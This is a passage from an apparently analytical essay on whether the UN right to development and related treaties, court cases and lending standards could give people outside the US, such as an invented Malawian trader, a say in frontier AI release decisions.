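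Under Articles 3 and 4, states have duties that extend beyond their borders. They have primary responsibility for creating national and international conditions that favour development. They must cooperate to remove obstacles to it and take steps, alone and together, to formulate international development policies. Article 4(2) adds that effective international cooperation is essential to provide developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities", which today might include computing power.

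A UN task force on the right to development, quoted by Subedi, said that states have this responsibility when they act together in global and regional partnerships, when they make policy for their own country, and when they adopt policies that affect "persons not strictly within their jurisdiction". The last case is the most useful for AI because it means that a government should consider foreigners when it acts alone. However, Article 3(3) requires states to cooperate "with each other", so governments owe that duty to other governments. As Mussi points out, the articles also do not define effective cooperation or specify which steps a state must take.

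### What counts as meaningful

Governments and scholars can read the participation clauses as a right to be consulted or as a right to share in the decision. Mussi concludes that the Declaration does not settle the question, and its text supports both readings.

Those who favour giving participants a share in the decision can point to Article 1(2), which ties development to the right of peoples to self-determination. They can argue that a people allowed only to comment on plans has little self-determination. Subedi takes self-determination here to mean, at a minimum, that minorities have a right to participate in both designing and carrying out development policies. But Article 2(3) gives states the right to formulate policy, and a state that needed the participants' agreement would lose part of that right. The word "encourage" in Article 8(2) also suggests something well short of shared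 power.

Mussi takes a middle position. She argues that participation is meaningful only if it can influence the outcome, and that this applies to every policy, process and project related to development. She reports that Deva, as Special Rapporteur, reached the same view in paragraphs 40 and 41 of his July 2025 report to the General Assembly on financing for development.

This reading excludes much of what organisations call participation. The New Haven officials who asked for a show of hands on a finished grant proposal would fail the test, as would a developer that invited comments on a new safety policy on the day it took effect, at least for that version. A developer that consulted the public while it still had several options and was willing to change its plans could pass without giving anyone a veto. A good L1 process on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose would probably be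 enough.

The test is weaker in practice than it looks because it requires only the potential for influence. A developer that reads every comment and adopts its draft unchanged can still claim to have passed. Critics will struggle to prove otherwise unless the developer has to publish its reasons.

Deva's interpretation does not bind any state either, but critics can cite it as an authority. He has since written a report, *Participation in development: taking the right to development seriously*, which the UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled for discussion on 11 September.

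### Vague duties and governments that claim the right

Critics have long complained that the right is too abstract to apply. Mussi cites scholars who think its content does not translate easily into obligations that a state could carry out, and she also finds the Declaration's state duties vague. She raises the possibility that the right works less as a separate entitlement than as a framework for interpreting other rights, because Article 9 says that all its aspects are indivisible and that each must be read in the context of the whole.

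The Expert Mechanism rejects the charge that the right is vague, maintaining that Article 1 makes its main features clear. Mihir Kanade, then chair of the Mechanism, told the Human Rights Council in 2022 that the vagueness was a false normative myth. He has a point about who holds the right and what they are entitled to. Article 1 is no more abstract than many provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and states later turned those into detailed treaties.

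The reply is less convincing on duties. In 2025 the Expert Mechanism published a study of how the right should apply to international development cooperation. According to Mussi, the study set out principles for cooperation but no minimum level of aid or enforceable standards, and it did not clearly divide responsibilities among states. If the UN's specialists did not specify each state's duties almost forty years after the Declaration, a claimant will find it hard to do so.

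A related criticism is that states have never agreed on what development is. Subedi calls it relative to time and place, and notes that in a wide sense every country is developing. Participants in a United Nations (1990) consultation on implementing the Declaration found that people were only gradually coming to understand how the right related to other fields. According to UN Geneva (2023), Deva presented six obstacles to the right at the Human Rights Council, including conceptual confusion and lack of participation.

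Supporters can answer that people dispute the content of most rights, and that legal bodies work it out by deciding cases. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights did this for the right to development when it ruled on the eviction of Kenya's Endorois community, applying the binding version of the right in the African Charter. But the 1986 Declaration created no court or complaint body to decide such cases.

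The most serious worry for the public is that governments will claim the right for themselves. Subedi thinks the Declaration can be read as making states right-holders too, because it gives them a right to formulate development policies and names "peoples", whom governments usually claim to speak for. States could then bring claims against other states. A government might demand more foreign investment in the name of its people's right to development while jailing people who oppose a project.

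On an honest reading, a government cannot use the Declaration to justify silencing its critics. Article 2(1) makes the human person the central subject of development. Under Article 6, states should remove obstacles to development that result from violations of civil and political rights. According to the preamble, promoting some human rights cannot justify denying others.

But governments and their organisations often use "participation" to mean a seat for the state. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wrote *Input for the Special Rapporteur on the Right to Development* (2026) for Deva's report on participation. The paper calls for more democracy in the UN Security Council, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The case for these reforms is strong, and people in poorer states might well gain from them. But the new seats would still go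 to governments, and a person whose government ignores her would be no closer to being heard. The same problem would arise if AI companies or rich states included Malawi's government in their decisions and considered Malawians consulted.

### A claim from Malawi

In an invented case, a developer in California is about to release a model that can hold a convincing telephone conversation in Chichewa. A market trader in Blantyre, who takes most of her payments by mobile phone, expects fraudsters to use it. She wants the developer to delay the release until somebody has tested the safeguards in her language.

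She holds the right because Article 1(1) gives it to every human person. She can also reasonably argue that her objection concerns development, since her livelihood depends on a payment system that the model could undermine. It is harder for her to find someone who is obliged to give her a hearing.

Malawi owes her the most. Article 2(3) entitles her to participate in shaping its national policies, which could cover how banks guard against cloned voices, whether ministries buy the model, and what Malawi's diplomats ask for abroad. If the government settles all this without consulting anyone, she has a good complaint. She can also cite the African Charter, which binds Malawi as a party and includes a right to development. But Malawi did not decide to release the model. It could try to block the service at home, but that would do little to stop a fraudster using it from another country.

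Malawi could take up the trader's case with the United States. Under Article 3(3), the two states should cooperate in eliminating obstacles to development, and large-scale payment fraud would be one. The claim belongs to Malawi rather than to the trader, so it depends on whether her government thinks it is worth a dispute with a much more powerful country. If Malawi does raise it, the United States could offer to train some police officers and treat that as cooperation. Articles 3 and 4 do not oblige the United States to hear the trader or to ask the developer to wait.

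She might also try to claim against the United States directly. On the UN task force's reading, a state has responsibilities when its policies affect people outside its jurisdiction, but she would need to identify such a policy, and the release was a company's decision. She could argue that the American government chose to rely on voluntary controls, as it did in the White House Accord, and that this choice exposed her to the fraud. The argument is plausible, but it depends on counting a decision not to regulate as a policy towards foreigners. American officials would dispute that, and could add that their country voted against the Declaration. She would do better to quote the Vienna declaration of 1993, which the United States accepted, though it is not binding either.

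The developer has no obligations to her under the Declaration, and she cannot enforce the developer's responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles. If the developer sells the model in Malawi, she could cite the Expert Mechanism's study on foreign companies and ask for notice and consultation. The developer could reply that the study is only advice and that it has no operations in her country.

She also has nowhere to take the dispute. The African Commission hears complaints against African states, not against the United States or a Californian company. She can write to the Special Rapporteur, who can raise her allegations in letters to the American government and the developer but cannot order either to do anything.

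The claim fails because the executives who decided to release the model owe her nothing under the Declaration, and the governments that do owe her something did not make that decision. The right may be more useful to her at home, where she could press ministries and banks to make testing in Chichewa a condition of buying the model. That would give the developer a commercial reason to do the tests, although a small one, because Malawi is a small market.

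### How UN bodies and scholars have applied the right to AI

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025), written mainly by researchers at universities in Europe and Africa, observes that most writing on AI and human rights has treated the right to development as a side issue. It examines how AI systems reproduce and alter cultural knowledge, who profits from that knowledge, and whether AI will widen existing economic and digital divides. It also examines the cultural and developmental assumptions that developers build into their systems, a subject closer to the decisions that frontier companies make.

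Their most useful idea for the Malawian trader is that a state's duties should depend on its capabilities. Their main example comes from climate law, where the Kyoto Protocol applied the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every state has to act on climate change, but the rules recognise that states' capabilities differ. If the same principle applied to AI, the United States would owe more than Malawi because it has the developers, the computing power and the testing institutes. But Kyoto set numerical limits on industrialised countries' emissions, and the right to development has no equivalent. A duty to help poorer states is also different from a duty to listen to them, since a rich state could pay for data centres across southern Africa without asking anyone there about the next AI model.

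The Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development (EMRTD) first planned a study of AI, regulation and the right to development. By the time the UN Human Rights Office issued its *Call for input for EMRTD study "Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights"* (2025), cultural rights had replaced regulation. A study of regulation would have had to consider who writes the rules for developers and whom they consult, which a study of cultural rights can largely leave aside.

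The Mechanism's discussion of AI in October 2025 was mostly about culture. UN Geneva (2025) reports that speakers discussed how AI was changing the way people make and distribute art, the risks to creativity, and possible benefits for preserving culture. Jordan, Venezuela, China, Ecuador, Nigeria and Pakistan took part. China is the only one of the six with frontier developers, and the United States was not among the speakers.

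Several organisations that made submissions took a broader view. *EMRTD study "Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights, and the Right to Development"* (2025) came from two digital rights groups, Derechos Digitales and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), which has 73 member organisations, mostly in the global South. In its account of the submission, APC warns that AI systems are becoming gatekeepers of culture and identity as well as promoters of them. Gatekeepers have power over other people, which raises the question of who controls these systems.

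IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice's *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025) objects that the debate on AI and cultural rights concentrates too narrowly on matters such as authors' interests in their work. It lists risks including the capture of the infrastructure through which societies produce knowledge, which it connects to neo-colonialism. This criticism is close to the complaint from which the right to development began. It concerns who owns and directs the technology, which better copyright rules would not address.

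South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) comes closest to addressing a frontier AI decision. It raises the issue of concentration in the AI market and calls on states to avoid or stop deploying AI that poses undue risks. A state that followed this advice might refuse to use a dangerous model in its public services. But the advice concerns what states deploy, so the trader in the Malawian case could use it to make requests of her own government but not of the developer.

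Klentiana Mahmutaj, the Expert Mechanism's chair, prepared the draft study. Experts including Nathan Walker, one of Kriebitz's co-authors, discussed it at UN headquarters in New York on 22 April 2026, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI, Cultural Rights*. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) then scheduled a debate on the final study (A/HRC/63/40) for 14 September.

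The study's final title is still *Artificial intelligence, cultural rights and the right to development*. A study with that scope can recommend how developers should treat languages, artists and heritage, and how people should get access to the technology. Its title and preparation suggest that it belongs to the debate about culture and access. Citing it on who should take part in decisions to train, release or pause a frontier model would require finding a passage that goes beyond its stated subject.

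On the day set for that debate, a more senior UN official spoke directly about frontier developers. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said companies at the frontier, mainly in China and the United States, had the responsibility and the ability to reduce risks immediately. He said all human rights were at risk, and named life, food, privacy, health and security. He asked the companies to strengthen their controls, share lessons from safety incidents, and assess their effects on human rights against agreed safety standards. A developer could do all three without consulting the public, and Türk has no power to make it do any of them.

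## How non-binding rights become binding law

States can turn a declared right into binding law by writing it into a treaty. Courts can give a declaration some legal force by relying on it when they interpret a treaty that already binds a government. A legislature can also write a declaration into national law. People have won enforceable rights to participate in each of these ways, mostly in disputes over land and the environment.

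### From Rio to Aarhus and Escazú

Several UN human rights treaties began as General Assembly declarations. Mussi lists five, with gaps of two to thirty years between declaration and treaty.

| Subject | Declaration | Treaty adopted | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | 1963 | 1965 | 2 |
| Torture | 1975 | 1984 | 9 |
| Discrimination against women | 1967 | 1979 | 12 |
| Enforced disappearance | 1992 | 2006 | 14 |
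| Rights of the child | 1959 | 1989 | 30 |
| Right to development | 1986 | None | 40 so far |

The first five rows of the table all show rights that became binding. Other declarations, such as the 1998 one on human rights defenders, have never led to a treaty, so this path to binding law is less reliable than it appears from the table. Even so, the right to development has now been non-binding for longer than any of the rights that became binding were.

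The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, has led to more binding law on public participation than any other declaration. Under Principle 10, people should have access to environmental information that public authorities hold, an opportunity to take part in decisions, and effective access to courts and other remedies. Like the Declaration on the Right to Development, the principle was not binding.

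Six years later, at Aarhus in Denmark, European governments and some of their neighbours turned Principle 10 into a treaty, which came into force in 2001. Article 6 of the Aarhus Convention covers decisions on whether to permit projects such as nuclear power stations, refineries and large chemical plants. The authorities must inform the "public concerned", which includes anyone the decision is likely to affect, and must let them participate early, "when all options are open". They must then take due account of the result of that participation and publish their decision with reasons. These duties would also help outsiders detect influence.

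The Aarhus Convention also protects people across borders, since its parties may not discriminate by citizenship, nationality or place of residence. In 2017 its compliance committee, which hears complaints from the public, found that the United Kingdom had broken the Convention by not giving people in Germany a reasonable chance to learn about the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station and take part in the decision on it. A resident of Bavaria therefore had a binding right to participate in a foreign government's decision and a body to hear her complaint, while the market trader in the Malawian example has neither. But the committee cannot cancel a permit. Britain had already approved the plant, and construction continued.

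Latin American and Caribbean states took much longer to adopt their own treaty on Principle 10. They did so at Escazú in Costa Rica in 2018, 26 years after Rio, and the treaty came into force in 2021. The Escazú Agreement adds a duty to protect people who defend the environment, which matters in a region where campaigners against mines and dams are often murdered. Ratification has been uneven, and Costa Rica's legislature shelved the agreement in 2023 even though the country had hosted the final negotiations.

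Principle 10 has not produced a universal treaty either. Nearly all the parties to the Aarhus Convention are in Europe and Central Asia, although Guinea-Bissau joined in 2023. China has not joined. The United States never signed the Convention, although it belongs to the UN regional commission that sponsored the negotiations. African states included the right to development in a regional treaty, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, in 1981, five years before the UN declared that right.

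Principle 10 still advanced faster than the right to development, probably in part because it is narrower. A government can meet it by changing its own planning procedures, and many European governments already had environmental assessment laws to build on. The right to development also includes a duty to cooperate, which rich states suspect could cost them money and reduce their control of international institutions.

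The Aarhus model would need changes to fit frontier AI. In countries that are party to the Convention, it already gives the public a say over some of the industry's buildings, such as large gas plants that power data centres, but not over the models that run in those data centres. Article 6 applies when an authority decides whether to permit an activity, and training runs don't need a permit in the United States. Governments that wanted an Aarhus convention for AI would first have to create a permit requirement or place a duty to consult on developers themselves. They would also need the United States or China to join.

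### What the draft Covenant would require

The idea of a treaty on the right to development is almost as old as the Declaration. In a UN transcript of an April 2026 session of the Expert Mechanism, Zamir Akram, the Pakistani diplomat who chairs the UN working group on the right, traced the idea to the UN's 1990 consultation. The Human Rights Council did not ask him for a text until 2018, and five legal experts drafted it. Akram submitted the final version, *Draft international covenant on the right to development* (2023), to the Council, which passed it to the General Assembly that autumn.

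Mihir Kanade, who led the drafting, told the April session that the experts had published all the comments, along with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. Outsiders can therefore trace who influenced the text. He said the experts' general rule was to accept suggestions that strengthened the draft rather than weakened it. A government that wanted a more modest treaty therefore had little to gain by taking part.

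The Covenant would be firmer on participation than the Declaration. Under Article 8(4), states "shall ensure" popular participation in making and carrying out development laws, policies and practices, while under the Declaration they only "should encourage" participation. The new clause adds "through appropriate means", which leaves the method to each government. It also covers only development policy, so, like the Declaration, it is hard to apply to a private company's decision to release a model.

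Article 11 deals with companies, which the Declaration ignores. A state would have to take all "necessary, appropriate and reasonable measures" to stop companies that it can regulate from impairing people's right to development, at home or abroad. The duty would apply in any of three situations:

- some of the conduct happens on the state's territory
- the company has the state's nationality
- the state already has a legal duty to oversee the company's business

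A company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. The United States would therefore have a duty to oversee OpenAI and Anthropic, and China its own developers, even when the harm occurred in Malawi. Indigenous Peoples Rights International's *Comments on the Second Revised Text of the Draft Convention* objected that an earlier draft left unclear whether Article 11 covered transnational corporations. The final text mentions business activities "of a transnational character", but only in its clause on the duty to oversee.

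This would fill the largest gap in the trader's claim, because a government with power over the developer would owe her a duty. She would still have to show that the release had impaired her right to development. Fraud that emptied her mobile account would be fairly strong evidence. It would be harder to argue that the developer impaired her right simply by not consulting her. Article 4(2) gives everyone a right to participate in development, but a product launch may not count as development. The United States could also argue that its voluntary accord with the developers was a reasonable measure.

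Article 21, a less prominent clause, might do more for her. States would take steps to set up legal frameworks for assessing the risks and impacts of their policies and of the companies they can regulate, both before and during the conduct being assessed. A law of this kind could require a developer to test its safeguards in Chichewa before release, though Article 21 does not require anyone to consult Chichewa speakers about the results.

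Article 13(4)(d) would commit states to giving the governments of developing countries more representation and voice in decisions at "all international economic and financial institutions". That wording clearly covers the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but not obviously a summit on AI safety, a technical standards body or a network of government testing institutes. Mussi doubts the clause would shift much power even in the institutions it covers, because the language is vague and powerful states resist the change.

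The Covenant is weakest on enforcement. Under Article 26, a yearly conference of the parties would examine reports that states submit voluntarily. Article 28 would establish a body of independent experts to promote compliance "in a non-adversarial and non-punitive manner". Disputes between states could go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agreed, and any party could leave the Covenant on a year's notice.

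Individuals could ask the expert body to comment on their situation, but only if they had suffered because states failed to cooperate. The Malawian trader could complain that the United States had not worked with Malawi against fraud, but not that Malawi had made its AI policy without consulting her, even though consultation is the duty most clearly owed to her. According to Mussi's summary of the drafters' commentary, they wanted to avoid duplicating existing human rights committees and to add something those committees lack.

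Article 28 extends the procedure's reach by referring to the failures of "States" instead of "States Parties", and the commentary confirms that the drafters did this deliberately. The experts could therefore comment on the conduct of the United States even if it never ratified the treaty. Mussi finds it hard to imagine how ordinary people would work out that a failure of cooperation between governments had harmed them. A trader might need a university or a campaign group to build her case, and the result would be an opinion she could quote.

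### Where states stand on the Covenant

The General Assembly's human rights committee voted in November 2024 on a resolution that took note of the draft. Third World Network reports 129 votes in favour, 25 against and 30 abstentions. Voting for the resolution did not commit a state to ratify anything, so support for a binding treaty may be smaller.

Global Policy UN Watch's *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development* (2024) records states' arguments about the right to development. The United States objected that the right appeared to protect states instead of individuals. Hungary, speaking for the European Union, said many questions remained about the form and substance of a treaty. New Zealand and Switzerland supported the goal but did not think a binding instrument was the way to reach it. Chile abstained, complaining that the right's content was unclear and that only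 a few voices had been heard in the negotiations.

Kanade regarded some of the opposition as purely political. He pointed out that governments that reject collective rights have already accepted one, since the first article of both 1966 Covenants gives all peoples the right to pursue their own development. This is a good answer to the claim that human rights can belong only to individuals, but it doesn't address Chile's question about what a party would have to do. Akram said that a group of states from the global North had chosen to stay out of the negotiations, which makes it harder for those states to complain that they weren't heard.

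At the April 2026 session, Akram urged states to adopt the text in time for the Declaration's fortieth anniversary. He warned that reopening it for negotiation in the General Assembly could delay, dilute or derail it. Uganda, which chairs the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries, supported negotiating and adopting the Covenant. Akram's strategy might produce a treaty sooner, but most of the states with the money and the technology would have played little part in writing it.

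World leaders marked the anniversary at the UN in New York on 23 September 2026. ANI reported that India called for early adoption of the Covenant. In *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*, a report for the Chinese state news agency, Zhang (2026) writes that China's representative, Sun Lei, wanted states to move forward with drafting a convention. The African Group called for "meaningful operationalization" of the right, Zhang reports, which may or may not mean a treaty. António Costa, president of the European Council, spoke of people's ability to shape their own future and of a more inclusive multilateral system, but Zhang reports no European commitment to a binding text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI could drive exclusion and division, according to allAfrica.

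Diplomats met again in New York on 30 October, at an event that China organised with the UN human rights office. Uganda's representative called for a move "from reaffirmation and words to implementation" (China Daily, *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development*, 2026). For the Declaration's 40th anniversary on 4 December, the UN scheduled a two-hour commemoration in Geneva rather than a negotiation (United Nations, *Commemoration of the 40th Anniversary of the Adoption of the Declaration*, 2026).

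The General Assembly can move a draft treaty forward when enough states want it. In December 2025, it called a conference in Manila for early 2027 to conclude a treaty on protecting people in disasters, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. Akram had asked for the same kind of conference for the Covenant in 2023. At the December meeting, American diplomats explained why they now voted against many texts that states used to adopt by consensus, so the United States is unlikely to change its position on the Covenant soon.

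If states adopted the Covenant, it would come into force after twenty ratifications, which supporters could probably get. But the treaty would have little effect on frontier AI unless China or the United States ratified it. An American president would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it, and the United States is the only UN member that has not ratified even the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

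Chinese ratification is more plausible, and Article 11 would then oblige China to control its own developers. The government might still read the participation clauses narrowly. At the October event Sun said that without development "there would be no human rights to speak of", and China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. Under Article 27, parties could add a protocol on AI that defined meaningful participation in decisions on thresholds and releases, but it would bind only the states that accepted it.

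### The Endorois and Ogiek cases

African bodies have applied the right to development under Article 22 of the binding African Charter, which gives all peoples a right to economic, social and cultural development and requires states to ensure it.

The Endorois are a herding community from around Lake Bogoria in Kenya's Rift Valley. From 1973, the Kenyan government evicted them to create a game reserve. They lost a case in the Kenyan High Court in 2002 and took their complaint to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in 2003. In 2009 the Commission found that Kenya had violated several of their rights under the African Charter, including the right to development.

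The Commission's reasoning included what it called a "two-pronged test". Development must come about through a fair process and leave people better off. Failing on either count violates the right, so a government cannot excuse a bad process by pointing to a good result. Mussi thinks this gives the right unusual legal force. She also notes that the Commission did not specify how much better off people have to be.

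Kenya failed on both counts. Officials had presented the reserve to the Endorois as already decided and gave them no chance to shape the plan or their own role in it. The community then lost its grazing land and its free access to the lake and to religious sites, and received little of the income from tourism. The Commission said Kenya would have to obtain the community's free, prior and informed consent for any future project with a major impact on Endorois land. It drew on the non-binding 1986 Declaration to help determine what the binding Charter required.

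The Commission can only make recommendations. It asked Kenya to recognise the community's ownership, return the land, pay compensation and share the reserve's income. Kenya registered the community's representative organisation, a step that required little of it, and some access and revenue-sharing followed. In 2014 the government appointed a task force to study the decision, but it achieved almost nothing. By the mid-2020s, about fifty years after the evictions began, Kenya had still not returned the land.

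The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments are binding, decided a similar case. In 2009 the Kenyan authorities gave the Ogiek, a community of hunters and beekeepers, thirty days to leave the Mau Forest. Kenya does not allow individuals to sue it directly in the Court, so the Commission brought the case for them. In 2017 the Court found that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's right to development by repeatedly evicting them without effective consultation. It also faulted Kenya for leaving them out of decisions on health, housing and other programmes that affected them. The judges interpreted Article 22, which protects the right to development, in the light of another non-binding text, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

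In a second judgment in 2022, the Court ordered Kenya to pay the Ogiek nearly 158 million shillings (about 1.3 million US dollars at the time), give them collective title to their land, and consult them effectively on future projects. In November 2023, Kenyan officials evicted hundreds of Ogiek from part of the same forest. The binding judgment let the community demand a specific sum and cite a court order, but in practice it restrained the government hardly more than the Commission's recommendations had.

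Both cases concern a community with a known territory, a government that controlled it, and a loss the judges could identify. People around the world whose jobs or bank accounts an AI model threatens would have trouble proving any of these.

The trader could use this route against her own government because Malawi is one of the few African states that let individuals go directly to the African Court. If Malawi introduced AI into its public services without consulting anyone, she could bring a case after trying the national courts, and Endorois would be a useful precedent.

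A petitioner in Malawi with a claim against the United States could try the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which judges petitions against that country by the American Declaration of 1948. She would have to persuade the Commission that she was subject to American authority, and the American government considers the declaration non-binding and often disregards the Commission's findings. A court could review a decision to release a model only if a state with frontier developers accepted both a binding right to participate and the court's power to hear claims from foreigners. Even then, the court would have to act far faster than the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights did in the Ogiek case against Kenya, where the first judgment came eight years after the eviction notice. A frontier model is obsolete long before that. Challenges to a government's rules, or to the thresholds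 a developer applies across releases, would suit the courts' pace better than challenges to a single release.

### British Columbia puts a declaration into statute

The governments most concerned by the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples were slow to support it. When the General Assembly adopted it in 2007, only Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand voted against it. Under Article 32(2), governments should consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their land, particularly mines.

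Canada later dropped its objections, and in November 2019 British Columbia's legislature unanimously passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act. One purpose of the Act is to affirm that the UN declaration applies to the province's laws. Under section 3, the government must take "all measures necessary" to make those laws consistent with it. Legislators left open whether a court could enforce that duty or the government could carry it out at its own pace.

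The Gitxaała Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation challenged the province's system for registering mineral claims. A licensed prospector could register a claim online in minutes, and officials did not consult the First Nation on whose territory it lay. In 2023 a judge agreed that Canada's constitution required consultation, but held that the Act had not put the UN declaration into provincial law and that courts could not enforce section 3.

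In December 2025, the province's Court of Appeal reversed the second part of that ruling by two votes to one. Canada had opposed the UN declaration in 2007, but the majority held that the Act had incorporated it into provincial law with immediate effect, and that judges could decide whether a particular law was consistent with it. They found the mineral claims system inconsistent with Article 32(2). The dissenting judge did not think the legislature had given the courts this role.

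The premier, David Eby, responded by promising to amend the Act. He argued that elected representatives, not the courts, should control the province's reconciliation with Indigenous peoples. His own party had introduced the Act, and it had caused the government little trouble as long as officials could treat it as a timetable for gradual reform. Business groups also feared that the ruling would put other provincial laws in doubt. A legislature can change an ordinary statute by a simple majority, so a declaration that becomes law through such a statute depends on continued political support. The First Nations would keep their constitutional right to consultation whatever the legislature did, but the public has no such protection against an AI developer.

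Domestic law is the most promising route for frontier AI, because a legislature can bind companies directly and courts can enforce its laws. California is home to several frontier developers and has already regulated them. It could also require developers to publish draft safety thresholds, accept comments from anyone in the world and answer the main objections. US federal agencies already accept comments from people abroad on draft rules. Congress could override this requirement, and a later California legislature could repeal it.

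Legislators would also have to decide what the courts could review. The First Nations won because officials were granting mineral claims, a government act that judges could examine. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block a release would create a comparable government decision for AI, though he did not propose it to increase public participation. Without such a decision, the law would have to let people sue the company itself, which California declined to do for the penalties in SB 53.

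### A binding clause that requires little

A treaty on AI already contains a clause on public consultation. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. Under Article 19, each party "shall seek to ensure" that important questions about AI systems are, as appropriate, "duly considered through public discussion and multistakeholder consultation".

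Nearly every part of that sentence weakens the duty. A government that must "seek to ensure" something has complied if it tried. The clause covers only "important questions", and the government decides which ones are important. "As appropriate" lets it decide whether a given question needs consultation. "Multistakeholder" usually means companies, academics and campaign groups, so a round table with developers could count towards compliance. The clause sets no deadline, so a government could hold its discussion after a model's release. The clause also does not require anyone to publish reasons or to hear people in other countries.

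| Text | Binding | What the state owes | Where an excluded person can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on the Right to Development, Article 2(3) | No | Development policies based on "active, free and meaningful participation" | Nowhere under the Declaration |
| Aarhus Convention, Article 6 | Yes | Early participation, due account of the result, published reasons | National courts and a compliance committee |
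| Draft Covenant, Article 8(4) | Not yet | Popular participation "through appropriate means" | Nowhere, unless states also failed to cooperate |
| Indigenous rights declaration, Article 32(2), in British Columbia | Yes, under the 2025 ruling | Good-faith consultation to obtain consent | Provincial courts |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 19 | Once in force, for its parties | An attempt to have important questions discussed | No complaint body under the convention |

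A binding text can require less than a non-binding one. A government that followed the 1986 Declaration would do far more for the public than one that did only what Article 19 requires. Development banks have made consent a condition of some loans, which can require a borrower to obtain it even where no treaty does.

Binding status still has some value. A party to the convention would have to report to the other parties on how it was implementing it, and critics could call a complete absence of consultation a breach of international law. National judges might also use Article 19 to interpret vaguer domestic rules, as the African Court used the Indigenous rights declaration. The clause would help campaigners more if a government had first written a clear duty into its own law.

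The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It was still not in force at the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures. China has not signed. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements with developers.

Ratification alone would not bring the earliest frontier AI decisions under the convention. The convention generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers most training runs. Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take other suitable measures.

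A party would have to go well beyond the convention's text to give people a say before a release. The United Kingdom, for example, could pass a law requiring its AI Security Institute to publish draft testing standards, invite comments from home and abroad, and explain which comments it had accepted. Parliament could pass the same law without ratifying the convention.

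## How participation rights work in development projects

Since the 1980s, development banks have required borrowers, as a condition of their loans, to consult the people whose land or livelihoods a project affects. A company that breaks this condition can lose the loan, whereas it usually loses nothing by ignoring a UN declaration. The affected people are not parties to the loan and can seldom go to court over its terms, so they depend on the lender to enforce the borrower's promises.

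The World Bank and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), both lenders in the World Bank Group, have built much of this system. The World Bank lends to governments, while the IFC lends to private companies, buys shares in them and finances banks that lend to other companies. The IFC is the closer model for AI developers because it works with private companies.

### Consent as a loan condition

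IFC's current Performance Standards date from 2012 and cover subjects such as labour, pollution and resettlement. To get IFC's money, a company must agree in its contract to meet them. If its project could seriously harm local people, the company must consult them, incorporate their views into its decisions on matters such as compensation, and tell them how it did so.

Performance Standard 7 gives Indigenous peoples a stronger right. A company needs their free, prior and informed consent if its project would affect land they traditionally own or use, move them off that land, significantly damage heritage essential to their identity, or use their cultural knowledge commercially. Other communities have only a right to be consulted, so a farming village may be unable to refuse a mine that its Indigenous neighbours could.

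The standard states that consent has no universally accepted definition. It requires the company to document a negotiating process that both sides accepted and evidence that they reached agreement. Consent can exist even when some members of the community openly object. This stops one household from blocking a project, but the outcome then depends heavily on who speaks for the community, and a company will be tempted to negotiate with the leaders most willing to agree.

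Communities also tend to be asked for consent late, because lenders usually get involved after a government has chosen a project and a company has chosen a site. In 2018, representatives of Indigenous communities in Nepal agreed to the Upper Trishuli-1 hydropower plant, which IFC helped finance. The government had already signed an agreement with the developer in 2016. The communities could still bargain over benefits, but they were in a weak position to argue for a different project.

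IFC's staff check the company's evidence before IFC releases the money, and IFC can withhold later payments if the company falls short. This works only if the staff check thoroughly. IFC invested in Jordan's largest solar plant without requiring adequate information about who used the land or proper consultation with them. Herders lost their livelihoods without suitable compensation. The public knows this because members of the Al Balqa tribes complained to IFC's complaint body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which investigated and described its findings in its annual report (CAO (2025)).

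### From a complaint to the lender's board

The World Bank's complaint body, the Inspection Panel, opened in 1994 and was the first of its kind at an international organisation. Two or more people who believe a Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, can ask the Panel to investigate. Its three members examine whether the Bank followed its own policies, including those on consultation, but do not judge the borrowing government.

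The Panel can investigate only with the approval of the Bank's Board, whose directors represent member governments. In April 2026 the Board accepted the Panel's recommendations to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate a forest project in Indonesia, according to the Inspection Panel. If the Panel finds a breach, the Bank's managers propose an action plan, which also goes to the Board. Managers report on these plans twice a year, most recently in the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025).

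By May 2026, the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, the law professors Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter write in *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (Inter Press Service, 2026). That is about six a year. In the 2025 financial year, it processed eight new requests and registered six, according to the Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*. These numbers are small for a lender of the Bank's size, which could mean that most projects go well, or that few people know about the Panel or dare to use it.

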